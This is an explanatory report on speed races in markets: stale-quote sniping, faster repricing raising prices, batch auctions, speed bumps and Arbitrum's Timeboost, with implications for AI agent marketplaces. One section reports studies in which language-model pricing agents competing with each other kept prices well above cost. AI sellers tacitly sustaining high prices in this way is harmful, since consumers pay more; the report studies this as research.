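The link between fast price-posting and lower spreads grew stronger during the COVID-19 crisis, when trading costs rose sharply across the market. That counts against the worry that fast market makers disappear when investors most need them. Ibikunle and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as precise causal effects, because fast firms choose which stocks to trade. Accepting a posted price also covers much more than sniping. Still, the results suggest that the benefits come mainly from fast firms that post prices, and the harms from those that accept other firms' prices.

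A market maker who can cancel quotes faster can offer a narrower spread, but this advantage disappears if snipers, who need the same technology, get faster too. In London, even the six fastest firms lost about £170 per £1 million on quotes that others hit in races, compared with £193 for everyone else. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from quoting.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises a model by Menkveld and Marius Zoican of what happens when the whole exchange gets faster. Market makers can update stale quotes sooner, but fewer ordinary investors' orders are waiting in the queue to protect them from snipers. In the model, spreads widen only if news is frequent compared with investors' trades. Other research, on blockchains, where trades take effect in batches called blocks, finds that more frequent blocks reduce losses for those who supply quotes.

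These benefits don't depend on rewarding traders for being a few microseconds faster. Computers that watch thousands of prices and update quotes without a person's help would be just as useful if they took a tenth of a second longer. An investor saving for retirement gains nothing when a price becomes correct 5 microseconds sooner. Budish and colleagues argue that exchanges could keep the automation and remove the race by collecting orders and clearing them together, for example every tenth of a second.

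### When would agents race like this?

A stale-quote race needs an offer that anyone can accept, a public change in what the item is worth, and several parties ready to act on it. Stock exchanges provide all three. According to *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026), traders in most electronic markets know the rules and can see current offers, past trades and public news. When two agents haggle over a folding bike in private messages, no third party can see or accept a $65 offer.

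Private haggling can still produce a race between the two agents. If news raises the bike's value after the seller's agent has made a binding offer, that agent will try to withdraw the offer before the buyer's agent accepts it. If the two agents are equally fast, the seller loses the race half the time. Such races will be rare, though, whereas a FTSE 100 share had one every minute. If news that raises the bike's value comes once a month on average and an offer stands for 30 seconds, the chance that news arrives while the offer is open is about 1 in 86,000.

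A shop's posted price is much more exposed because it stands all day and anyone can accept it. Suppose the shop selling refurbished folding bikes at $65 has 20 in stock when the maker announces the end of production, which raises their value to $80. If agents buy all 20 before the shop reprices them, the shop misses out on $300. If it sells 200 bikes between such announcements, it would need to charge $1.50 more per bike to recover that. Its ordinary customers would then pay for the race, as investors do on an exchange.

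Sniping bikes is less profitable than it looks, though, because the sniper has to store each bike, find a buyer and ship it, while a trader who snipes a share can resell it moments later. If that extra work costs $15 a bike, reselling brings no profit, and only people who want to ride one have a reason to hurry. A shop is also harder to snipe if it can refuse an order after receiving it or limits each customer to one bike.

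Shops may create stale prices by copying prices from elsewhere. Dark pools, private trading venues that don't display their orders, often take their prices from a public exchange. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pool trades made after the copied price had gone out of date. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side 96% to 99% of the time. A shop whose software copies a competitor's price once an hour would have a similar weakness, and agents that watched the competitor directly could exploit it.

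Scarce goods can set off a race without any news. If a concert hall sells 500 tickets at $50 and thousands of fans would pay $120, each ticket is worth $70 more than its price from the moment sales open. The hall chose the low price on purpose, so nobody is trying to cancel a stale quote. Buyers can't outbid each other, so the $70 gain on each ticket goes to whoever arrives first, and faster agents don't reduce it. The same is true of limited-edition shoes and tables at popular restaurants.

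Sellers who compete for one buyer are in a different position because they can cut their prices. This competition benefits the buyer unless the buyer's agent favors the first proposal it receives, as most buyers' agents did in Microsoft's simulated market. That bias would make sellers race to respond first when they could otherwise compete on price.

Where such races develop, language models will probably not make the decisive move. They take seconds to answer, while a short program that watches a listing and buys below a set price can act in milliseconds. An agent could set the price limit in advance and leave the purchase to such a program, much as trading firms moved their algorithms from software onto specialised hardware. A household's agent that read and considered each listing before buying would usually lose a ticket to a reseller's program, even if it negotiated well.

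## Can sellers who reprice faster raise prices for everyone?

Sellers who reprice faster can in theory raise prices for everyone, and an Australian petrol market behaved much as the theory predicts. If one seller can respond quickly to a price cut, its slower rival gains less by cutting, and both may charge more than if they set prices at the same time. This doesn't require the sellers to agree on prices or either one to act first, and responding within a day is often fast enough.

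### Two bike shops

Suppose two shops sell similar refurbished folding bikes, which cost each shop $40. When their prices are equal, each sells 20 a week. For every dollar more that one shop charges, it loses one sale a week to the other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses the same example in different units.

Let s and f be the two shops' markups, the amounts they charge above $40. The second shop earns f·(20 − f + s), which is highest when

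f = 10 + s/2

If both shops choose prices at the same moment, the same rule holds for s. Both markups are then $20, and both bikes cost $60.

Now suppose the first shop can change its price only once a week, while the second can respond immediately. The slow shop knows that f will be 10 + s/2, so it expects to sell 20 − s + 10 + s/2 bikes, or 30 − s/2. Its profit, s·(30 − s/2), is highest at a markup of $30, so it charges $70, and the fast shop charges $65.

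At those prices the slow shop earns $450 a week. If the fast shop could not change its $65 price, the slow shop could cut to $62.50 and earn $506. But the fast shop would then cut its own price to $61.25, and the slow shop would earn only $422, so it doesn't cut its price.

| How the shops set prices | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's weekly profit | Fast shop's weekly profit |
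|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weekly, at the same moment | $60.00 | $60.00 | $400 | $400 |
| One weekly, one daily | $68.00 | $64.00 | $448 | $576 |
| One weekly, one hourly | $69.91 | $64.96 | $450 | $623 |
| One weekly, one instantly | $70.00 | $65.00 | $450 | $625 |
| Cartel | $70.00 | $70.00 | $600 | $600 |

The middle rows assume that buyers arrive evenly through the week. The slow shop's markup depends on the share of buyers, α, who arrive after the fast shop has had a chance to reply. The markup is 60/(3 − α) dollars, which rises from $20 when α is 0 to $30 when α is 1.

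Both shops gain from the difference in speed, while buyers pay about $6.90 more per bike on average. The fast shop earns more than it would in a cartel.

This gives sellers much less reason to race than stale quotes do. Going from hourly to instant replies adds about $2 a week to the fast shop's profit. If the slow shop bought equally fast software and both again set prices at the same moment, prices would return to $60 and the slow shop would lose $50 a week. It would gain only by overtaking the other shop, so the two might compete to be the faster one.

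### Allergy medicine at five retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They don't reveal which retailer is which. The table compares prices for identical products.

| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | – |
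| B | Within an hour, less often than A | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily, between 3 and 6 a.m. | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers, A and B, reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. Their reactions took about two to three days, so an agent that takes a minute to respond would have been fast enough. They may have needed that time to collect and process rivals' prices.

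To estimate how speed affected prices, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' prices and market shares, then calculated what the retailers would have charged if they had all set prices at the same moment. In the October 2021 version of the paper, unequal speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and cut consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay) by 4.1%. Profits rose by 22% for retailer A and by about 4% for retailers D and E. These retailers sell about $6 billion of personal care products a year. If the same effects held for all those products, consumers would be losing roughly $300 million a year.

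For these estimates, Brown and MacKay used Google searches as a stand-in for market shares and assumed that every retailer had the same costs. They also assumed that fast retailers reply before slow ones have sold much. But replies took two or three days, so this assumption may make the effect look too large.

The price gaps in the table don't measure the effect of speed either. In the fitted model, E charges 32% more than A with unequal speeds, and would charge 36% more if both set prices at the same moment. In the model, most of the gap comes from E's customers being less willing to shop elsewhere. Unequal speeds raise the general level of prices, by less than 2% at D and E and by 10% at B.

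### A petrol chain that lost sight of its rivals

Better evidence comes from Melbourne, where a legal settlement made one of five competing petrol chains slower to learn its rivals' prices. All five had subscribed to a service that sent them the prices at each other's stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Australia's competition regulator suspected that the service helped them keep prices high, and in the December 2015 settlement Coles agreed to leave it for five years.

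Coles could no longer follow its rivals' prices closely. It began changing its own prices much less often and responded less to nearby competitors. Its rivals could still follow Coles's prices because, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), the service sent people to record them once a day at three quarters of Coles's stations.

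Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, measured the effects:

| | Coles | Its four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per litre | up 5.9 Australian cents | up 3.4 cents |
| Market share | down 33% | up 45% on average |
| Daily profit | up 4% | up 38% to 77% |

The margins rose by roughly half. As in the bike example, the slow seller charged more and lost customers but still earned slightly more, while the fast sellers gained much more. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the settlement, which was meant to increase competition, gained the sellers a total of 33 million Australian dollars a year. The study covers only one market, and Coles lost information rather than the ability to change prices. Still, it compares prices before and after an actual change, whereas the allergy study relied on a simulation of the alternative.

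German petrol stations fit the theory less well. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises research by Assad and colleagues on areas with two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If unequal speed were the main cause, one adopter should have been enough to raise them. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations may have been colluding, or that each was using software that followed the other's price.

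### How this differs from collusion

When sellers collude, each one passes up a profitable price cut because it expects the others to punish it later. This works only if every seller cares about future profits. The slow bike shop doesn't need to think that far ahead, because a price cut would lose it money within the same week. The fast shop charges whatever earns it the most and isn't punishing anyone. MacKay and Brown told Britain's competition regulator that in such a market the fast firm "has simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals". MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that this is why antitrust law cannot solve the problem.

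Differences in timing can also weaken collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two sellers whose software learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable. Neither seller was faster on average, but the simulations varied how often the two changed prices at the same moment. Collusion was weaker when they changed prices at different times, although it largely survived if each program could see the other's current price. Making sellers update at different times might therefore reduce collusion, but giving one of them a lasting speed advantage could still raise prices.

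The line between the two is less clear when a seller commits to a pricing rule and leaves it running. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, give an example with different demand and no production costs:

| | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Speed advantage only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
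| Speed advantage and a lasting rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the fast seller's software charges 1.93 as long as the slow seller charges 2.15. If the slow seller charges anything else, the software immediately switches to its most profitable response. The slow seller's best alternative is then 1.14, which would earn it 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15, so it gains nothing by changing its price. The fast seller could earn more, about 1.44, by cutting its price to 1.38 while the slow seller charges 2.15, but then the slow seller would have no reason to keep its price up.

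Prices can rise even if the slow seller doesn't understand the fast seller's rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a slow seller that ignores its rival and nudges its price up or down according to its own profit. When the fast seller uses a simpler rule, moving its price in proportion to the slow seller's, the slow seller ends up charging 1.73 instead of 1.00. The result is theoretical, but fast reactions and rarely changed rules both exist in practice. One firm advertises software that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds, and sellers reprogram such software much less often than it changes their prices.

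### Language models that set prices

No published experiment appears to have given two sellers the same language model and let one reprice more often than the other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies the sellers' patience and their access to data, but not their speed.

The closest study is *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), in which two sellers offered identical goods and every buyer chose the cheaper one. In one version, the language-model agent revised its pricing plan only once every 25 periods. It still took 71% to 72% of the profits against four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. The agent won because it needed less experience to find a good price, not because it repriced more often. Language models' advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could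 use the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

When language-model agents competed with each other, those that chose a new price every period and saw their rival's full price history kept prices well above cost. When agents revised their plans every 25 or 50 periods, using summaries of their own results, prices drifted down towards cost. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market where the goods differed, and found that hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the most difference. This fits the bike example in one respect, because a seller can't respond to a price cut without seeing it.

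Differences between models can also produce a pattern that looks like unequal speed. Lee had small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek set prices simultaneously in markets with four sellers. Google's Gemini opened with the highest prices and, once a market had settled, responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more. Gemini ended up like the slow bike shop, even though it could reprice as often as the others.

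### When buyers have agents too

If agents make buyers quicker to switch, prices fall, but they are still higher when one seller can reprice faster than the other. Suppose each bike shop now loses two sales instead of one for every dollar it charges above the other's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge $50. If the fast shop can respond immediately to the slow shop's price, the slow shop charges $55 and the fast shop $52.50. Buyers pay much less than before, but the difference in speed still raises the slow shop's markup by 50% and the fast shop's by 25%. Petrol buyers already switch readily. Studies cited by Byrne and colleagues estimate that a station loses 10% to 30% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%, yet margins in Melbourne still rose.

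Price data helps buyers only if they compare prices. The Melbourne settlement also opened the price data to makers of consumer apps, but few drivers used the apps. Conjeaud and colleagues cite evidence that a German scheme to make petrol prices more visible to drivers increased competition. Agents could make such comparisons routine, but Buecheler and colleagues found that some models largely ignore price when choosing headphones and coffee machines. Agents built on such models would make buyers less likely to switch, and markups would rise.

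Buyers' agents could worsen the problem by waiting for lower prices, even though waiting makes sense for each agent's own principal. Suppose the slow shop cuts its price from $70 to $62.50 while the fast shop is still at $65. An agent that expects the fast shop to respond can wait for it to drop to $61.25 and save another $1.25. If every agent waits, the slow shop gains nothing by cutting first, so it never does, and buyers keep paying $70 and $65.

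Agents that buy as soon as a price drops push prices down, because they reward the shop that cuts first. If half of the week's buyers bought before the fast shop could reply, the prices would be $64 and $62. If nearly all did, both prices would be close to $60. A standing order to buy below a set price would do this without haggling, but the buyer would give up the chance of a slightly lower price from the fast shop.

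Haggling in private could also help, since the fast shop can't respond to a discount it never sees. But a buyer's agent might show the fast shop the slow shop's $62.50 quote and ask it to do better. That would reveal the discount, and a slow shop that expected this would have less reason to offer it. Asking each shop for a single sealed quote would avoid the problem, because neither could respond to the other's price. In this example, both would offer $60.

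## Which market rules take away the reward for being first?

Batch auctions come closest to taking away the reward for being first. They collect orders for a while and clear them together, regardless of which arrived earlier, so rivals have to compete on price. Delaying every order by the same amount does not change who comes first. Random delays make a small lead less valuable, but traders can improve their odds by sending many copies of an order. Auctioning a head start keeps the reward and sells it to the highest bidder. When the blockchain network Arbitrum tried this, three firms won almost every auction in the first year. Major stock exchanges have not switched to batch auctions, probably in part because they earn money from selling speed.

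### How a batch auction sets one price

Suppose a marketplace for identical refurbished folding bikes clears its orders once a minute. During one of those minutes, five buyers' agents and five sellers' agents each send a sealed order for one bike. When the minute ends, the software sorts the buyers from the highest limit to the lowest and the sellers from the lowest to the highest:

| Most the buyer would pay | Least the seller would take |
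|---|---|
| $80 | $45 |
| $72 | $52 |
| $66 | $60 |
| $58 | $70 |
| $50 | $78 |

In the first three rows the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and in the fourth it is below. So three bikes can be sold, and any price from $60 to $66 suits exactly those six people. The software might pick the midpoint, $63, for all three sales. The other four orders wait for the next batch.

In continuous trading, the result would depend on when each buyer and seller arrived. If the $72 buyer arrived while the only bike on offer was priced at $70, that sale would go through at $70. In the batch, an order that arrives in the third second has the same effect as one that arrives in the fifty-eighth.

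Batches also protect a seller whose price has gone stale. Suppose a shop is asking $65 for its last bike when news raises the bike's value to $80. The shop has until the end of the minute to change its price. If the news comes too late for the shop but two buyers' agents react in time, they bid against each other until the price reaches about $80, and the shop keeps the gain. An agent can profit from the stale price only if no one else reacts in time.

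Sometimes rivals can't outbid each other, as with concert tickets at a fixed price, and the market has to choose between them at random. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for how much a lead is then worth. If a batch lasts L, the slower trader lags by d, and the opportunity appears at a random moment, the slower trader wins with probability

(L − d)/(2L)

A trader who lags a faster rival by one millisecond wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches and 33% with three-millisecond batches. A language-model agent might lag a faster rival by 30 seconds. It would then win 25% of the time with one-minute batches and 47.5% with ten-minute batches. The tenth-of-a-second batches that Budish and colleagues suggested for stock exchanges would be far too short for such agents.

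### Batches in the laboratory and on exchanges

In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) tested batch auctions on people who controlled trading programs. In each group of six, participants could post prices as market makers, snipe stale quotes or stay out, and could switch at any time. For a fee, they could cut their delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. Twelve groups traded continuously and twelve in three-second batches. The table shows the average share of traders who chose each option and the average spread in experimental currency.

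| Market | Rule | Market makers | Snipers | Paid for speed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Continuous | 54.0% | 31.0% | 56.1% | 0.226 |
| Calm | Batch | 78.1% | 20.8% | 19.7% | 0.103 |
| Volatile, few investors | Continuous | 30.2% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 0.677 |
| Volatile, few investors | Batch | 78.8% | 14.5% | 31.7% | 0.179 |
| Volatile, more investors | Continuous | 40.1% | 49.5% | 69.2% | 0.709 |
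| Volatile, more investors | Batch | 72.9% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 0.147 |

Batches cut sniping most in the volatile markets, where stale quotes were most common. Spreads fell to nearly 0.1, the lowest the software allowed. A fifth to a third of traders still paid for speed in the batch markets, although in theory nobody should have. A programming mistake may have encouraged them slightly, because the software filled equally priced orders within a batch by time of arrival. Aldrich and López Vargas say this affected very few orders. They built the experiment on Budish and colleagues' model, so it shows that people behave roughly as the model predicts, not that real markets resemble the model.

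European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* gives Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse's Xetra as examples. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites an April 2026 document from the EU's markets regulator, which shows that ordinary continuous trading lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to frequent batch auctions. Investors are evidently willing to use these auctions. But fast firms can still race in the continuous market, so this evidence doesn't show that batch auctions end the race.

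There is less evidence on replacing continuous trading altogether. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites an analysis of German electricity data, which found that switching to batches would reduce trading volume but make prices less noisy and trading cheaper. Taiwan's stock exchange, by contrast, has switched from frequent batches to continuous trading.

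Batching makes everyone wait, including people in a hurry, and nobody knows until the end whether their order will go through. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* treats both as real drawbacks. A tenth-of-a-second wait would hardly bother an investor, but agents need longer batches. If an offer stays available for an hour on average, waiting for a ten-minute batch to end would lose about 8% of deals. That may be acceptable for a folding bike, but not for a taxi.

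Making batches very short to avoid the wait can defeat their purpose. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), more frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader reaches a batch and has no rival to bid up the price. Longer batches narrow the spread in this model, and so does faster trading, because more fast traders arrive in time to compete with each other.

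### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a delay that a market adds to incoming orders. If two agents answer after 2 and 3 seconds and the market adds 10 seconds to each, their orders arrive after 12 and 13 seconds, and the faster agent still wins. A delay can change the result only if some agents are exempt from it or its length varies at random.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested the effect of speed bumps, which delay trading, with 56 students in Toronto. In groups of three, the students competed to be first to an outdated price quote worth 100 coins, while a computer acting as market maker tried to cancel it. Before each round, they could spend part of an allowance on a faster connection. With no speed bump, they spent 75% of the allowance. Delaying both the students and the market maker made little difference, but delaying only the students cut spending by 20%.

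The computer took five seconds on average to cancel, so delaying the students' orders by two seconds gave it a one-in-three chance of cancelling before any could arrive. Whenever it failed, the fastest student still took all 100 coins, so students kept paying for speed. Longer delays cut this spending further, but none eliminated it.

The best-known speed bump belongs to the American exchange IEX, which delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX says the delay protects its clients from traders who have learned from other exchanges that a price on IEX is stale. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) points out that the delay exempts hidden orders, whose prices IEX automatically adjusts to follow the best price elsewhere. IEX can therefore correct those orders before a delayed trader can exploit the old price. About 80%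 of IEX's trading was hidden at the time.

*Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) found that trading costs fell when IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016. The study compared stocks that moved to the new system on different dates, and costs fell more for those that had already traded heavily on IEX. IEX's intentional access delay may not explain the whole drop, because the change in status also meant that other traders could no longer ignore IEX when it had the best price. The results on how well prices reflected information were mixed.

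In Canada, a speed bump may have hurt traders on other exchanges. In September 2015, TSX Alpha began to delay most orders by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. For a higher fee, traders could post and cancel offers above a minimum size without the delay. If a pension fund wants more shares than any one exchange offers, its broker sends orders to several exchanges at once. The orders to other exchanges go through immediately. Fast traders on Alpha can see those trades, realise that a large buyer is active and withdraw their offers before the delayed order arrives.

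Chen and colleagues found that posting offers on Alpha became more profitable after it introduced its speed bump. Traders on the other exchanges were left with more of the large, costly orders and widened their spreads, and total trading costs rose. Only traders who could react in under a millisecond benefited, so this speed bump created a new reward for speed. The size of the harm is disputed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* cites a study by Anderson and colleagues that found no effect on market-wide liquidity. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

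### Random delays

Random delays work more like a lottery. Since 2016, the currency-trading operator Thomson Reuters has delayed all orders except cancellations by up to 3 milliseconds, according to the same laboratory paper's survey of speed bumps. If each order gets its own delay, with every length up to D equally likely, an order that starts d behind still arrives first with probability

(1 − d/D)²/2

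With a random delay of up to 3 milliseconds on each order, a trader who is 0.03 milliseconds faster than a rival would win 51% of the time. The next table compares random delays with batching that breaks ties between equal orders at random, for an agent with a 30-second lead.

| Batch length or longest delay | Faster agent wins, batches | Faster agent wins, random delays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100% | 100% |
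| 1 minute | 75% | 87.5% |
| 10 minutes | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| 1 hour | 50.4% | 50.8% |

Batches and random delays both make an order wait half the stated time on average, but batches put the slower agent at slightly less of a disadvantage. Batches also let agents compete on price, which random delays do not. Some theorists expect random delays to make traders spend more on speed, because being fast is profitable when a rival draws a long delay. The Toronto experiment found no significant difference between fixed and random delays.

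### Fair ordering

Speed also helps when a trader can see a rival's bid before it takes effect and beat it, as on a blockchain. A sealed commitment prevents this. If Ann's agent wants to bid $80 for a bike, it attaches a long random number to the bid and publishes a scrambled version of the two, from which nobody can work out the bid. After the market has fixed the order of the bids, the agent reveals both numbers, and anyone can scramble them again to check that the result matches the published version.

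A bidder who dislikes how things are going could refuse to reveal a bid, so the market might require a deposit. It could also encrypt the bids with a key split among several computers, which together can open every bid without the bidders' help. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) notes that such systems often add complexity and delay. These systems also don't protect stale quotes, because every agent can see the news and knows what to order without copying anyone.

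Another approach is to have many computers agree on the order of arrival, so that a single operator can't change it. Each computer records the order in which messages reached it, and if most received A before B, then A goes first. Majorities can contradict each other, though. If three computers record the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. The system then has to treat all three messages as simultaneous or break the tie another way. When the computers do agree, the fastest agent still wins, so this approach doesn't take away the reward for being first.

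*DBO* (Goyal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that ranks traders by how quickly they respond once news reaches them. It is meant to let exchanges run in the cloud, where messages reach some traders later than others. Suppose a price change reaches trader A at 100 microseconds and trader B at 130. A takes 12 microseconds to respond and B takes 8, so their orders leave at 112 and 138. An ordinary exchange would probably put A first, but DBO puts B first because B responded faster after receiving the news.

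A trusted device next to each trader's computer records when the data arrived and stamps every outgoing order with the time since then. A second component at the exchange sorts the orders by these stamps. Before passing on an order, it waits for a signal from every trader that no faster response is still on its way. One bad connection can therefore slow the whole market, unless the exchange stops waiting for that trader.

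The exchange doesn't know which piece of data prompted an order, and Goyal and colleagues prove that no system can rank all responses correctly without knowing this. Their system, DBO, avoids the problem by releasing data in batches, which were at least 20 microseconds apart in their cloud tests. It guarantees the correct ranking only for responses that take less time than this gap, and it doesn't cover news from outside the exchange. In the same tests, it handled 125,000 trades a second and kept latency below 100 microseconds for 99.9% of them.

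DBO makes cable length irrelevant but still rewards faster computers. This is intentional, and the DBO paper criticizes batch auctions for removing the advantage of a faster response. DBO would do little for a slow negotiating agent, whose delay comes mostly from the model and hardly at all from the network.

### Selling a head start

Arbitrum processes transactions in bulk before recording them on the Ethereum blockchain. It handled them in order of arrival until April 17, 2025, when it began auctioning a head start through a system called Timeboost. Traders send sealed bids for each coming minute, and bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute starts. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if nobody else bids. During that minute, the network processes the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive and holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds.

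A rival who sees the same opportunity as the winner can beat it only by getting a transaction in more than 200 milliseconds earlier.

The auction is an alternative to a wasteful race. On networks like Arbitrum, messages take unpredictable routes, so a slightly faster connection may not help. Traders instead send many copies of the same transaction, hoping one gets through first, and pay fees for those that fail. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, argue that selling priority turns this spending into income for the network.

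The data support the argument for the first two months after Arbitrum launched its auction. Relative to four similar networks, bursts of identical transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations, and revenue rose by about as much. Arbitrum was the only one of the five to adopt the auction, so something else that happened there at the time could explain part of the change.

Messias and Torres followed Timeboost for a year and were much more critical. The share of Arbitrum transactions that failed fell only from 13.83% to 12.61%, and 30.49% of transactions with the head start failed. They conclude that the auction moved spam into the fast lane. Both studies can be right, because traders might send fewer copies of a transaction and still see many of them fail. Messias and Torres also don't compare these failure rates with those of other networks.

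Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. Two of them, Wintermute and Selini Capital, mostly exploit price differences between Arbitrum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. The third, Kairos, buys the head start and resells it to other traders, one transaction at a time.

On February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding competitively and began to get their head start through Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) found in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* that this cut the winner's typical payment from 62.7% of its own bid earlier that month to 14.8% once the market had settled. Estimated trading profits stayed about the same, so the head start was still valuable, but Arbitrum received less of that value.

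Arbitrum tried to recover the money by raising the minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether, Ethereum's currency. Over the next week, only 194 of about 10,000 auctions attracted bids, and Arbitrum restored the old minimum. Öz and colleagues do not claim that the firms agreed to stop competing. Firms also have a legitimate reason to buy from a reseller, because bidders in the main auction must pay for a whole minute before they know what opportunities it will bring. The average winner used the head start in only 11% of the blocks of transactions processed during its minute.

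Auctions favour whoever has the most money, as critics object, but so do races that require private cables. An auction's proceeds can at least go to the market's users, though this benefit depends on real competition between bidders, which Arbitrum had for ten months and then largely lost.

### How traders game the rules

When a market processes orders in random order, traders can improve their odds by entering under many identities. Suppose ten agents want a concert ticket that costs $70 less than it is worth to them. If each enters once, each has a 10% chance of getting it. If one agent enters from 91 accounts and the other nine enter once each, that agent has a 91% chance.

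Charging for each entry reduces the number of entries, but not necessarily the amount that agents spend. In Capponi and Zhu's model, with a fixed fee c per entry, each of N equal rivals for a prize worth V enters

V·(N − 1)/(N²·c)

times. At 10 cents an entry, each of the ten agents enters 63 times. At $1, each enters about six times. Either way, they spend about $63 in total on a $70 gain. If the fees go to the concert hall, it has in effect raised the ticket price. A fee of $6.30 would bring everyone down to a single entry.

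*Time Is Money* (2026) cites a warning on the Ethereum blockchain's software project that randomly ordering equally priced transactions encourages spam. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) explains that spammers can then take early positions without paying more than anyone else, whereas ordering by fee makes those positions expensive. *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026) discusses charging for every transaction, including failed ones, and notes that a lottery open to everyone still favours people with more capital and better infrastructure. A market could instead limit each person to one entry, but it would then have to verify identities.

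First come, first served also encourages spam. *Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models traders who learn of an opportunity only after a delay. Instead of waiting to learn of it, they make repeated paid attempts, hoping that one lands just after the opportunity appears.

An agent that can send its order two seconds before a batch closes can use more recent information than one that needs thirty seconds. If orders are sealed, the faster agent can't see its rivals' bids, so it gains only the ability to react to late public news. A random closing time, as in a candle auction, makes waiting riskier.

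The rule for ties also matters. Some designs divide the available goods among tied bidders in proportion to their orders, which gives bidders a reason to order more than they want. If 10 bikes are for sale and two shops offer the same price, one asking for 10 bikes and the other for 90, the second shop gets 9, but it risks having to buy 90 if more sellers turn up.

*Deals with the operator.* Whoever runs a batch auction might be able to read the sealed orders before it closes, and could sell that information or add an order at the last moment. DBO likewise depends on the cloud provider not tampering with the timing devices. Splitting the decryption key among independent computers makes a secret deal harder, because a trader would have to bribe several operators instead of one. It doesn't protect against an advantage that the operator sells openly, as TSX Alpha did with its exemption. It also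 wouldn't have kept Timeboost's prices up, because the main bidders could lower them just by buying from the same reseller.

### Why exchanges may not adopt the cure

Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). One likely reason is how they make money. In a talk published as a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Eric Budish explains that modern stock exchanges earn their money from data and speed, not trading fees.

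Goyal and colleagues cite a Nasdaq charge of $600,000 per customer for space in its data centre and a direct data feed. They say exchanges have between tens and a couple of hundred such customers. A hundred customers would bring in $60 million at that price, but batch auctions would give them much less reason to pay. Exchanges also want fast firms to stay because those firms post many of the prices at which other investors trade.

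An exchange that is alone in slowing trading can't count on attracting enough investors to make up for the slowdown. IEX, which delays orders, had about 2% of the American market in 2017. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* argues that exchanges adopt speed bumps to compete with other exchanges, so they design them to maximise their own profits. This could explain why TSX Alpha sold an exemption to the fast firms that gained most from its delay.

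Regulation may be another obstacle. American exchanges must give immediate access to their prices, and under staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), intentional delays of less than a millisecond count as negligible. A batch of a tenth of a second is a hundred times as long, so an American exchange might need the SEC to change its position before adopting one.

Capponi and Zhu suggest that exchanges would accept auctioned priority more readily because they could keep the proceeds. Timeboost earned about $7.1 million in its first year, but the average price per auction fell from $10–$30 to less than $6 after Kairos took over. An exchange that gave up its data-centre fees for auction income would rely on a handful of trading firms to keep bidding against each other.

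A company that runs a marketplace for agents could have a similar conflict of interest if it also sells the models. Anthropic and OpenAI already charge more for faster responses, and a marketplace that ignored small leads would give users less reason to pay for the extra speed.

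## How could agent marketplaces and the law stop a race to be first?

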